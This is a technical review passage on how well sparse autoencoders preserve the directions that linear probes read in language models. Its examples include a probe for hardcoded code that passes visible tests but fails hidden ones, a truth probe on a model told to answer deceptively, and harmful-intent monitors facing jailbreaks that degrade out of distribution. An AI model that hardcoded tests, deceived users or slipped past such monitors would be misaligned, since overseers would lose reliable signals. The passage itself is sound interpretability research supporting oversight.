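Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency mattered in the SAE's training text or in the language model's, because the two frequencies were very similar. Kissane and colleagues kept the language model fixed and changed only the SAE's training text. This changed how well the SAE rebuilt the refusal direction, so frequency in the SAE's training text has an effect by itself.

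A simple calculation shows why a feature's frequency should affect whether an SAE learns it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) consider features that are either absent or present at a fixed size, each of which a single latent can reconstruct, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Whenever a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. A latent for a feature that occurs on a fraction p of tokens therefore reduces the average loss per token by p(1 − λ), so the best SAE with N latents covers the N most frequent features.

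If features differ in size as well as frequency, the squared error that a latent can remove grows with pm², where p is the probability that the feature is active and m is its size. For a rare feature, pm² is almost exactly the variance that the feature adds along its own direction, so changing the training text changes how heavily that direction counts in the SAE's loss.

Rarity can also affect SAEs for images. In one set of bird photographs, very few birds had purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that concept showed any. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) attributes this failure to the concept's rarity.

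The refusal experiment changed both how often the SAE's training data contained harmful instructions and how often it contained the end of any instruction. The direction r comes from the tokens at the very end of an instruction. A Pile document wrapped in the template has only one such position, however long it is, while a conversation has one for every exchange. The Pile SAE was therefore probably trained on fewer activations from the ends of instructions, harmful or not. Measuring the total FVU at those positions alone would help to separate the effects of the two frequencies.

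The lack of a dedicated latent also doesn't prove that the information is lost. Templeton and colleagues note that one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. For refusal, the reconstructed difference of means, r̂, is more relevant evidence because it includes the contributions of all the latents, and r̂ was also worse for the Pile SAE.

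Kissane and colleagues suggest either training much wider SAEs on varied text or adapting SAEs to the domain of interest. Width may help less than the frequency rule implies, because an SAE can use extra latents to cover a continuously varying feature, such as a position on a circle, more finely instead of learning new features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common feature of this kind absorbed so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. They don't know whether real SAEs behave like this, and some of their more realistic toy features stopped absorbing latents early.

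Adapting the SAE has its own cost. On the Pile, the chat SAE's splice cost was more than twice that of the Pile SAE.

### Base-model SAEs on chat models since 2025

The closest follow-up, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), uses larger models and TopK SAEs. The SAEs had 65,536 latents, 100 of them active, and were trained on web-text activations from six base models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Moving from web text to chat data raised the total FVU by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%, so the change of text again mattered more than the change of weights. FVU hardly rose for Qwen2.5, which the paper attributes to conversations in the base model's training data.

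They then tried to rebuild the refusal direction of Gemma-2-2B's chat version from the base model's SAE. They picked the latents whose activity rose most on harmful prompts and fitted non-negative weights to their decoder directions.

| Latents used | Cosine with r | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.991 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.912 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.811 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.738 |

Together, 64 latents account for about 26% of the squared length of r, compared with the roughly 3% expected from 64 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When Galichin and colleagues instead chose 64 latents by their activity in the base model, the cosine reached only 0.34, and the two sets shared just five latents.

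The paper interprets this as evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing features in new situations. Adding the rebuilt direction to the chat model's activations made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts, so the part the latents capture does influence the model. But the missing 74% is just as important for judging what the SAE preserves.

That figure probably overstates the loss in the full reconstruction. The fit uses at most 64 latents and excludes those that are more active on harmless prompts, such as the third latent in Kissane and colleagues' chat SAE. A full reconstruction uses 100 latents on every prompt, and the set varies between prompts. Galichin and colleagues' result shows that the sparse description of r can be poor even when total FVU rises only modestly. It doesn't show that chat data would have improved that description, because they didn't report this test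 for the SAEs they also trained on chat data.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used total scores to compare SAEs on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. SAEs trained on the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned model as SAEs trained on it directly, except at the deepest of the six layers tested. They suggest that the base SAE at that layer misses directions that matter for following instructions, but they didn't measure the error along any particular direction. Their formula for variance explained also divides by the average squared length of x without subtracting the mean activation, so an SAE can raise its score by rebuilding the mean alone.

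Researchers have both reused and adapted SAEs from base models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) took an SAE trained on the GPT-4o base model with pretraining documents and applied it directly to chat conversations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) fine-tuned a similar SAE on chat-formatted data before using it for probes. Google DeepMind (2025) included tools for the chat versions of Gemma 3 in Gemma Scope 2. The SAE in *Persona Features* has 2.1 million latents, 64 times as many as Kissane and colleagues' Qwen SAEs. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, it could represent concepts that occur only once in about two million tokens, so results from the Qwen SAEs don't reliably predict how much of the refusal direction it would lose.

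## Two published probes read from reconstructions

The refusal experiments compared averages over groups of prompts, but a probe in use must score one prompt at a time. Tiwari and colleagues used SAEs to analyse two linear probes published by other researchers, one for cheating in code and one for the truth of factual statements. For the code probe, they also measured how much of its margin comes from the reconstruction and how much from the error vector.

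### The code probe

Taufeeque and colleagues released the code probe in 2026. It reads the last token's activation at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B and separates correct solutions to short programming exercises from *hardcoded* ones, which pass the tests shown to the model but fail hidden ones. Tiwari and colleagues split the activations using the Qwen-Scope SAE for that layer and applied the probe's weights to each part.

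| Part of the activation | Probe margin | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation x | 3.84 | 100% |
| Reconstruction x̂ | 1.00 | 26% |
| Error vector e | 2.84 | 74% |

They concluded that the SAE's latents were not a suitable basis for explaining this probe, and kept it out of their main analysis.

They also removed latents to see what the probe depends on. To choose the latents, they trained a *mask*, which gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted contributions add up to the probe's margin. A penalty keeps most weights low. Removing the 50 latents with the highest weights flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructions but only 2.1% on original activations. Removing 100 latents flipped 4.5% of predictions on original activations, the most for any mask size.

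Removing the latents subtracts the same vector from the reconstruction and the original activation, so the margin falls by the same amount in both, but it starts lower on the reconstruction. If the removed latents contribute 1.2 to the margin of an average example, the margin on the reconstruction falls from 1.00 to −0.20 and the prediction flips, while the margin on the original activation falls from 3.84 to 2.64 and the prediction stays the same. A researcher who ran this test only on reconstructions would wrongly conclude that these latents explain the published probe.

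### Why 26% of the margin is not 26% of the accuracy

A probe can lose most of its margin and still classify just as well, because accuracy depends on how far apart the classes are relative to the spread within each class. The reported margins are single numbers, presumably averages, and the paper doesn't say whether they cover hardcoded solutions, correct ones or both. Averaging hides noise because positive and negative errors cancel. A shift that affects both classes equally can also lower the average margin without bringing the classes closer together.

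Suppose that 3.84 is the average margin of hardcoded solutions, correct solutions average −3.84, and the two are equally common. Within each class, the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.92, and the threshold is zero. The table shows three ways an SAE could reduce the hardcoded average to 1.00. Its last column gives the *AUROC* (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a random hardcoded solution scores higher than a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance.

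| Change | Average, hardcoded | Average, correct | Standard deviation | Fixed probe's accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | −3.84 | 1.92 | 98% | 0.998 |
| Shrinkage only | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 98% | 0.998 |
| Shift only | 1.00 | −6.68 | 1.92 | 85% | 0.998 |
| Shrinkage and noise | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.95 | 70% | 0.77 |

When the SAE only shrinks the probe's margins to 26% of their original size, the probe makes no additional mistakes. The last row adds the noise derived earlier for an SAE that scales its output along the direction as well as possible. The slope is 0.26 and the directional FVU is 0.74, so the noise variance is 0.26 × 0.74, or 19%, of the variance of the original margins. This noise makes the spread within each class slightly larger than before the SAE.

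The removal test is evidence against a pure shift, in which w·e is the same for every example. With a pure shift, the latents would carry everything that separates the classes, so removing the latents that best reproduce the margin should push many original margins across the threshold. Removing them never flipped more than 4.5% of the predictions, so the error vector probably carries much of the signal that the probe uses. Nobody has measured the noise for this probe, and how well it would still classify reconstructions depends on that noise.

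The mean and standard deviation of each class's margin on reconstructions would answer the question. The fixed probe's AUROC and accuracy on reconstructions would too. Shrinkage and shift don't change the AUROC, so a lower AUROC would be due to noise. If only the accuracy fell, the threshold would be in the wrong place. The AUROC of w·e alone would also help, because a high value would show directly that the error vector separates the classes. All of these numbers can be computed from activations that the margin split already requires.

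*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) applies PatchCore, a detector that finds defects by comparing image patches with normal ones, to SAE reconstructions from an image model. The detector kept 96% of its original AUROC on average across 40 categories. This ratio somewhat overstates what the SAE preserves, since a perfect detector would keep 50% of its AUROC even if the SAE destroyed all the relevant information. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), which transfers probes between models, avoids this problem by subtracting 0.5, the chance level, from both AUROCs before dividing. On that scale, a detector whose AUROC falls from 1 to 0.96 keeps 92% of its advantage over chance.

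### The truth probe

The truth probe, the paper's main subject, uses a setting from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025). In that study, Long, Fu and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to be dishonest and to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" incorrectly. Tiwari and colleagues took the layer 20 activation at the last token of each prompt and used a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents.

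The probe's direction follows a method that Bürger and colleagues published in 2024. It fits the activations on each dataset with

x ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P

where μ is the dataset's average activation, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The probe uses only t_G, the part of the difference between true and false statements that doesn't depend on negation. If all four kinds of statement are equally common, t_G is half the difference between the average activations on true and false statements. On original activations, it separates the two with an AUROC of 0.98.

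The paper doesn't report a margin split for this probe or its AUROC on reconstructions. It gives the reconstructions' average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations and normalized squared error of 0.21 as evidence that the SAE represents the activations faithfully. But Tiwari and colleagues themselves concluded from the code probe that researchers must check whether the reconstruction contains the probe's signal before interpreting the latents.

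The cosine and the squared error can't replace that check. They measure nearly the same thing, because if a reconstruction is scaled to minimize its squared error, that error is 1 − cos² as a fraction of the squared length of x. A cosine of 0.89 therefore gives an error of 0.21. Losing a single direction may barely change either measure. If the truth direction held 0.1% of the activations' squared length, deleting it from the reconstruction would lower the cosine from 0.890 to 0.889.

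Other results in the paper suggest that the SAE preserves a good part of this margin. Removing 16 latents chosen with a mask changed the probe's score on original activations by 40% on average, so these latents must contribute substantially to the score. The full reconstruction's share could still be smaller if other latents' contributions have the opposite sign.

The paper gives no values for the mask's training loss, which would have been even more informative. This loss is the squared difference between the real margin and the sum of the latents' contributions, divided by the variance of the margin. With every mask weight set to 1 and the SAE's offset included, it equals the directional FVU along the probe.

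Tiwari and colleagues used simple statements, which may also have made the truth direction easier for the SAE to preserve. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Long and colleagues found that true and false statements about cities separate along the top two principal components, as Marks and Tegmark had found, but that more varied statements do not. If the same holds in Gemma, the SAE might preserve the truth direction less well in ordinary conversations.

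### Possible reasons for the code probe's loss

The code probe seems to have lost more of its margin than the SAE's overall quality would suggest. Delisle and Tan excluded activations with extremely large norms and measured a total FVU of 0.28–0.33 for the Qwen-Scope SAEs at the nearby layer 18. Along a direction with an FVU of 0.3, an optimally scaled SAE would keep 70% of the variation in the margin. The code probe kept 26% of its average margin on reconstructions. The comparison is rough because the FVU was measured on Wikipedia text instead of code, and because a constant shift can change the average margin without changing its variation.

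The SAE and the code probe also use different versions of Qwen3-8B. *Qwen-Scope* lists its SAEs as trained on the base model, whereas the probe reads the further-trained version. Tiwari and colleagues call the SAE "matching" and don't discuss this difference. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested a similar mismatch on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Near the end of the instruction-tuned model, the base model's SAE explained only 50% of the variance, and the average cosine was 0.72.

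The truth probe's SAE doesn't have this problem. Lieberum and colleagues trained it on the instruction-tuned Gemma model, using ordinary documents wrapped in the chat format. They also found that base-model SAEs look worse on this model by FVU than by splice cost. They suggest that fine-tuning adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. A probe could still read such features, but a base model's SAE could not have learned them.

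The two probes may also differ in how their weights were chosen. The truth probe uses something close to a difference of means, while the code probe's weights could depend much more on low-variance components if training fitted them for accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weights of 150 trained probes with the probes' *activation patterns*, which are the weights multiplied by the covariance matrix. The patterns were almost identical to the differences of means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the patterns was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

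The published results can't separate these explanations because the two probes differ in so many ways. Computing the margin split along the difference of means, as well as along the code probe's direction, would show whether the SAE preserves the difference of means better. Repeating both measurements with an SAE trained on the post-trained model would show how much the mismatch contributes.

### What a probe reads and what the model uses

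Even an exact measurement of the loss doesn't show whether the model's output depends on what was lost. Tiwari and colleagues studied this for the truth probe by ranking the latents in two ways. The first used the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a latent's decoder direction aligns with the probe. The second used the gradient of the model's output to estimate how much a small change in a latent's activity would change the gap between the logits for "True" and "False".

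The rankings shared only two of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200, far more than expected by chance but still a small minority. The researchers then removed sets of 16 latents from the original activations and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen with the mask | 17.6% | 40% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
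| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the latents most aligned with the probe changed about a third as many answers as removing the latents chosen with the mask. Removing the probe-aligned latents took away 13.9% of the activation's length, so their weaker effect wasn't due to a small change in the activation. Removing the latents high in both rankings took away only 5.7% and changed twice as many answers as removing the probe-aligned ones.

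However, the mask also came from the probe, without any information about the model's answers. It did better because it accounts for how active each latent is, and only three of its latents were among the 16 most aligned. The experiment shows that decoder alignment is a poor guide to the latents behind the model's answers. Removing the whole truth direction still changed 18.1% of the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction is irrelevant.

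The latents high in both rankings probably change the answers mostly through the parts of their decoder directions that are perpendicular to the probe. Removing a latent removes those parts too, and removing these latents changed the probe's score by only 5%. It is therefore doubtful that they carry two thirds of the direction's effect (12.1% against 18.1%), as Tiwari and colleagues interpret the result.

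The changed answers also don't show that the latents control honesty, because the latents seem to make the model more likely to answer "True" whether or not that is correct. In one test on 800 statements, removing the latents high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Accuracy fell from 40%, already low because the model was instructed to deceive, to 33%.

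Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and control more systematically in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They constructed a series of directions between the best linear discriminant and the difference of means:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives nearly the full covariance correction, and a very large λ gives the plain difference of means. They measured each direction's AUROC as a probe, then added the direction to the activations and measured how much the model's behavior changed. They scaled each added direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

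In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for changing behavior was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The exact direction that worked best was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger effect than the difference of means, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for both tests. Adding a vector also shows only what the model can respond to, which may differ from what it relies on in ordinary text.

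Whether an SAE should preserve a probe's direction therefore depends on what the SAE is for. Explaining a deployed probe with latents requires w·e to be small, whether or not the model uses the direction. If the goal is to explain the model's behavior, what the reconstruction loses along that direction matters only if later layers use it.

A trained probe can also depend on a component that contains no information about the concept by itself. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is the concept, +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the second coordinate is the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives the concept exactly. If an SAE deletes the second coordinate, the average difference between the classes stays the same, but the probe's accuracy falls from 100% to 69%.

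This loss may matter even though the second coordinate has the same average in both classes. The model's later layers might perform the same subtraction as the probe, in which case the SAE has removed something the model uses. One can test this by splicing the reconstruction into the model and adding back only the error along the probe's direction, (u·e)u. If this moves the model's answers closer to the original ones than adding back an equally large part of the error along other directions does, the model uses what the SAE lost along the probe's direction.

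## Probes retrained on reconstructions

When Tiwari and colleagues applied the code probe to reconstructions without retraining it, it kept only 26% of its margin. A probe trained on the reconstructions can use information about the concept from anywhere in x̂. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the clearest test of such probes so far. They trained probes to detect harmful intent, meaning that a user's prompt asks a chat model for something harmful.

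### Detecting harmful intent

The label depends on the request, not the response. A prompt still counts as harmful if a jailbreak (text meant to get past a model's refusals) gets the model to comply.

For training, the researchers took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They wrapped some prompts in jailbreaks or in instructions that made them innocuous. The out-of-distribution set came from other sources and included harmless prompts that chat models often refuse by mistake. It used two jailbreaks and two innocuous instructions that the probe had not seen in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 test examples of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

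The probes use activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe on the original activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and test sets and just over 0.999 out of distribution. Smith and colleagues then trained new probes on reconstructions from two kinds of SAE. The original Gemma Scope SAEs were trained only on ordinary documents in the chat format, while the finetuned ones were also trained on real chat data. The table shows how much worse the new probes were than the original probe, presumably in AUROC.

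| SAE | Training set | Test set | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On the test set, the loss in performance is negligible for most purposes. Out of distribution, the chance that a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random harmful one rises from at most 0.1% to about 5%. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, accuracy at the best threshold would fall from about 99% to 88%. This drop would matter a great deal for a monitor that checks millions of prompts.

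Finetuning the SAE on chat data reduced the out-of-distribution loss by about a fifth. This fits the refusal-direction experiments, where chat data also helped, but Smith and colleagues give no error bars and warn that their setup may be very noisy. They also added the probe's own training prompts to the finetuning data, sometimes repeatedly, which should have helped if the SAE lost the concept only because harmful requests are rare in its training text. The added prompts made no significant difference to out-of-distribution probing, although the finetuning was short.

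### Why the loss may appear only on new data

A retrained probe may do well on familiar data because it relies on something that only correlates with the concept. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ in two components. An "intent" component reflects what the user wants, and a "wording" component reflects phrasing typical of the harmful training prompts. Within each class, the two components are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The class means are 4 apart on each component.

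The best probe on the original activations adds the intent and wording components, which separates the classes by 5.7 standard deviations. If the SAE deletes the intent component, a probe retrained on the reconstructions can still use wording to separate them by 4 standard deviations, so the AUROC falls by only 0.002.

Suppose the new data contains harmful requests in unusual wording and harmless requests that look dangerous. The class averages are still 4 standard deviations apart along intent but only 2.3 apart along wording. The original probe separates the classes by 4.5 standard deviations and the retrained probe by 2.3, so deleting the intent component now lowers AUC by 0.051.

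Smith and colleagues did not test this interpretation, but their data did contain correlations of this kind. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated the classes seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed the formatting differences they found, but the retrained probes could still have used any they missed.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) shows that a classifier can score well by relying on incidental correlations in a dataset. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a latent that responds mostly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a period. On three datasets of news topics, a latent that seems to track text length reached about 0.99. If an SAE's reconstructions lost all information about an article's topic but kept its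 length, a retrained probe could still score almost perfectly on a test set where length correlates with topic in the same way.

A much simpler explanation fits the harmful-intent results equally well. The SAE may shrink the distance between the classes by the same factor on every kind of data, which hardly changes AUROC when the classes start far apart but lowers it more when they start closer together. For two normal classes with equal spread, AUROC equals Φ(D ÷ √2), where D is the distance between the class means in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If D was 8 on the test set and 4.5 on the new data, halving both would produce losses close to the reported ones.

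| Explanation | D on test set | Loss | D on new data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE deletes the intent component | 5.7 → 4 | 0.002 | 4.5 → 2.3 | 0.051 |
| SAE halves D everywhere | 8 → 4 | 0.002 | 4.5 → 2.25 | 0.055 |
| Reported for Gemma Scope | – | 0.0018 | – | 0.048 |

The small loss on the test set is therefore weak evidence that the SAE preserved the concept there. Reporting D would help separate the explanations. In the example with the deleted component, the reconstruction keeps 71% of D on the test set and 52% on the new data, whereas under uniform halving it keeps 50% on both.

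The SAE may also reconstruct the new prompts less accurately. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives an extreme example from a toy problem with known hidden variables. An SAE with a more powerful encoder recovered the variables almost perfectly for combinations that occurred in its training data. It failed completely on a new combination, mapping every point onto variables that had occurred together in training. It is unclear whether this applies to harmful intent, because the original Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on neither set of prompts. Comparing the total FVU on the two sets would be an easy first check.

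Retraining a probe can make it less robust. In the two-component example, if the SAE adds noise of variance 3 to intent instead of deleting it, a retrained probe gives wording four times the weight of intent. On familiar data, the retrained probe has an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.994 for the fixed probe. On new data where wording has no relation to harm, its AUROC is only 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the fixed probe. The fixed probe's score on the out-of-distribution reconstructions would therefore have been worth reporting too. If it were clearly higher than the retrained probe's, some of the loss would come from retraining rather than missing information.

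Training another probe on reconstructions of the new data, and testing it on further examples of that data, would also test whether the signal is still in x̂. A return to an AUROC near 0.999 would mean that it is, and that the earlier probe had learned the wrong weights.

### Is harmful intent one concept?

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why SAE-based probes did worse than ordinary ones. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept of the model, in which case the ordinary probe would be combining many other concepts. It may also be a fuzzy concept that depends on the values of whoever wrote the labels, although they note that it would then be surprising for linear probes to generalise so well. The SAE's latents may match the underlying concepts poorly, or its dictionary may be missing important directions. The latents may also represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones,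 so restricting a probe to a few latents doesn't make it favour the real ones. They guess that several of these explanations are true at once.

Most of these reasons concern probes that use only a few latents, and not all of them explain the loss on reconstructions. If harmful intent is a mixture of many concepts, no small set of latents will capture it, but an accurate reconstruction would still preserve the mixture. Missing directions can explain both results. Mixtures and missing directions may also be connected, because a probe that adds up a hundred small components could lose accuracy on reconstructions if each component has too little variance for the SAE to learn a latent for it.

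The researchers called the results disheartening but not enough on their own to make them change course. They deprioritised basic research on SAEs because of these results and negative results from other groups.

### Probes on latents

Most studies of SAEs and probing fit their probes to the latents z and not to x̂. As noted earlier, a linear probe's score on x̂ is a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant:

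w·x̂ + c = Σ (w·dᵢ)zᵢ + (w·b + c)

Every linear probe on x̂ is therefore also a linear probe on z, so the best linear probe on all the latents fits the training data at least as well as the best one on x̂.

A probe on the latents can separate classes that a probe on the reconstruction x̂ cannot. For an SAE with 16,384 latents trained on 2,304-dimensional activations, a latent probe has 16,384 free weights, while a probe on x̂ has only 2,304. Suppose two latents have the same decoder direction, and one is active on harmful prompts while the other is active to the same degree on harmless ones. Both kinds of prompt then have the same reconstruction, so a probe on x̂ does no better than chance, although a probe on either latent classifies the prompts perfectly.

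A high score for a probe on all the latents therefore does not show that x̂ preserves the concept. A poor fit to the training data would be more informative, because no linear probe on x̂ could fit that data better. Both statements hold for probes trained without a weight penalty, and only on their training data. On new data, a latent probe can easily do worse than a probe on x̂, because it has many more weights and can overfit.

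A *k-sparse probe*, which is limited to k latents, instead measures how concentrated a concept is. If a concept is spread over 200 latents, a probe on x̂ may detect it perfectly while a probe on five latents barely beats chance. In the example of two latents with the same decoder direction, a probe on a single latent succeeds and a probe on x̂ fails. A probe on x̂ can therefore score higher or lower than a k-sparse probe.

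In the harmful-intent study, a probe on the best single latent could not fit the training set. Probes on five or more latents largely closed the gap to the ordinary probe, and about 20 latents were enough to fit the training set and generalise to the test set, but these probes still did distinctly worse on out-of-distribution data. The k-sparse probes and the probes trained on reconstructions both had trouble with this data. Only the result on reconstructions suggests that some information was lost, because the k-sparse probes could not use most of the latents.

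Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher and co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to the study on similar grounds. He expected that sparse probes might not generalise better than ordinary ones even with a perfect SAE, whose latents lack nothing. In his view, the sparse-probing experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, replied that a large gap still implies that the SAE failed to find the right concepts, whatever the reason. Marks's objection doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions, because with a perfect SAE x̂ would equal x and these probes would perform as well as probes on x.

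A probe on SAE latents can beat a linear probe on the original activations even when the SAE has lost information, because the encoder is not linear. Suppose a concept is present when some component of the activation is 3 or −3 and absent when it is 0. No linear probe on that component can separate the two cases. If one latent is active when the component is above 1 and another when it is below −1, the sum of the two latents separates them perfectly. In the online discussion that included Marks and the study's authors, one reader argued that a latent probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can, because latents contain strictly less information than activations. Latents do contain less information in any imperfect SAE, but the example shows that the reader's conclusion doesn't follow.

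The raw scores before the TopK step are a linear function of x. There are many more scores than dimensions, so the scores normally retain everything in the activation, and a linear probe on all of them can do exactly what a linear probe on x can. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* used an SAE for GPT-4o that keeps only 64 of about 512,000 scores. It attributes a loss of information to the TopK step, and finds that probes on the last token's raw scores are competitive with ordinary probes for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

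### How common the losses are

Nobody seems to have retrained probes on reconstructions of a language model's activations for a large number of concepts. One test covers only harmful intent, and *FaithfulSAE* covers only four text-classification datasets. The larger studies all train probes on latents instead of reconstructions, so they give at best indirect evidence.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the widest range of concepts, using 113 yes-or-no datasets on subjects from grammar to the news. They took the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, picked the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activity differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to them. They then tested whether adding these k-sparse probes to a set of five standard classifiers improved performance, using validation data to choose the best method for each dataset. They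 selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower when SAE probes were available. The probes also gave no consistent advantage with little training data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

The gap between these probes and ordinary ones arises both because the SAE loses information and because the probes use only k latents. The restriction to k latents clearly matters, since test performance rose with k on almost all datasets, for k up to 512. Performance also improved with L0, as expected if SAEs with a low L0 discard more of the relevant information. The SAE's width made almost no difference. This is a little surprising if the main problem is missing latents for rare concepts, though most of the 113 concepts are probably not rare in web text.

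Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the test data for eight datasets, for instance by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression on the original activations. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, and it did not activate on the French translation of the phrase.

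The choice of latents, rather than the reconstruction, could be the cause here. Another latent may respond to the French phrase, and its decoder direction may overlap with the English latent's. A probe on x̂ could then work in both languages, although neither latent does. Removing latents that seemed irrelevant to the task raised the AUROC on the changed data by only 0.02 to 0.05 for two datasets and did not help for a third, so spurious latents don't seem to be the main problem. Repeating the eight tests with probes on x̂ would show how much of the drop comes from the SAE's errors.

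In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use k-sparse probes on one, two or five latents, averaged over the tokens of a text. The 35 tasks come from five datasets and cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. Scores vary little between SAEs, and all are well above the 65% that a probe achieves with the same number of individual activation coordinates. This comparison does not measure how much the SAEs lose, because a few coordinates are a much weaker baseline than the full activation.

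Two other SAEBench tests delete latents and measure the effect on probes. They typically add the error vector back afterwards, so the change in the probe's score comes only from the deleted latents, and the tests can't measure what the reconstruction misses.

SAEBench already calculates nearly everything needed to measure w·e directly. One of its tests trains probes for the first letter of a word and compares the score on the original activation with the contributions of individual latents. Subtracting the contributions of all the latents and the offset from the original score would give w·e for every word. SAEBench uses these numbers to find cases where one latent encodes part of what another normally encodes, but it doesn't report w·e.

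Small differences in these scores may also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. For probes on one latent, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.5 percentage points for the difference to be reliable. The 5.5-point gain from whitening that Saraswatula and Klindt found exceeds this threshold, but many smaller improvements would not. The most reliable version, which was also k-sparse, used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and lowers the threshold for one latent to 0.4 points.

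Chanin also tested SAEs on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features. With 16 latents, probes on nearly every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy. Yet the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' decoder directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Like the AUROC on the harmful-intent test set, the probe scores had reached their ceiling and could not be used to distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones. Such synthetic data would also suit a test of x̂, since the features that an SAE with 4,096 latents has no room for are known in advance.

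*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) probed all 16,384 latents of a Pythia-160M SAE, about 160 of which were active per token, on eight SAEBench tasks. Average accuracy was 93.69% with the original SAE and 93.71% after a modification that improved its reconstructions. Better reconstruction therefore barely changed probe accuracy, as when Delisle and Tan bypassed PC1. Without the accuracy of a probe on the original activations, we can't calculate how much accuracy was lost by using the SAE. Even with that figure, the result would mostly indicate the highest accuracy a probe on x̂ could reach.

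### Image models

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared latent probes with probes on the original activations more directly, using image models. They trained SAEs on three encoders' final embeddings of ImageNet photographs, then fitted one linear classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the latents and another to the original embeddings. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the latents instead of the embeddings.

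| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| New photographs | +0.5 | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| Sketches | +1.2 | +0.3 | −3.4 |
| Unusually difficult photographs | +3.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other art | −8.8 | −1.8 | −4.1 |

Olson and colleagues emphasise the gains and conclude that SAE features improve generalisation. The gains could come from the encoder's nonlinearity or the larger number of weights, but not from additional information, since the SAE computes its latents from the embeddings. The researchers also suspect that more tuning would have raised the ordinary classifiers' scores.

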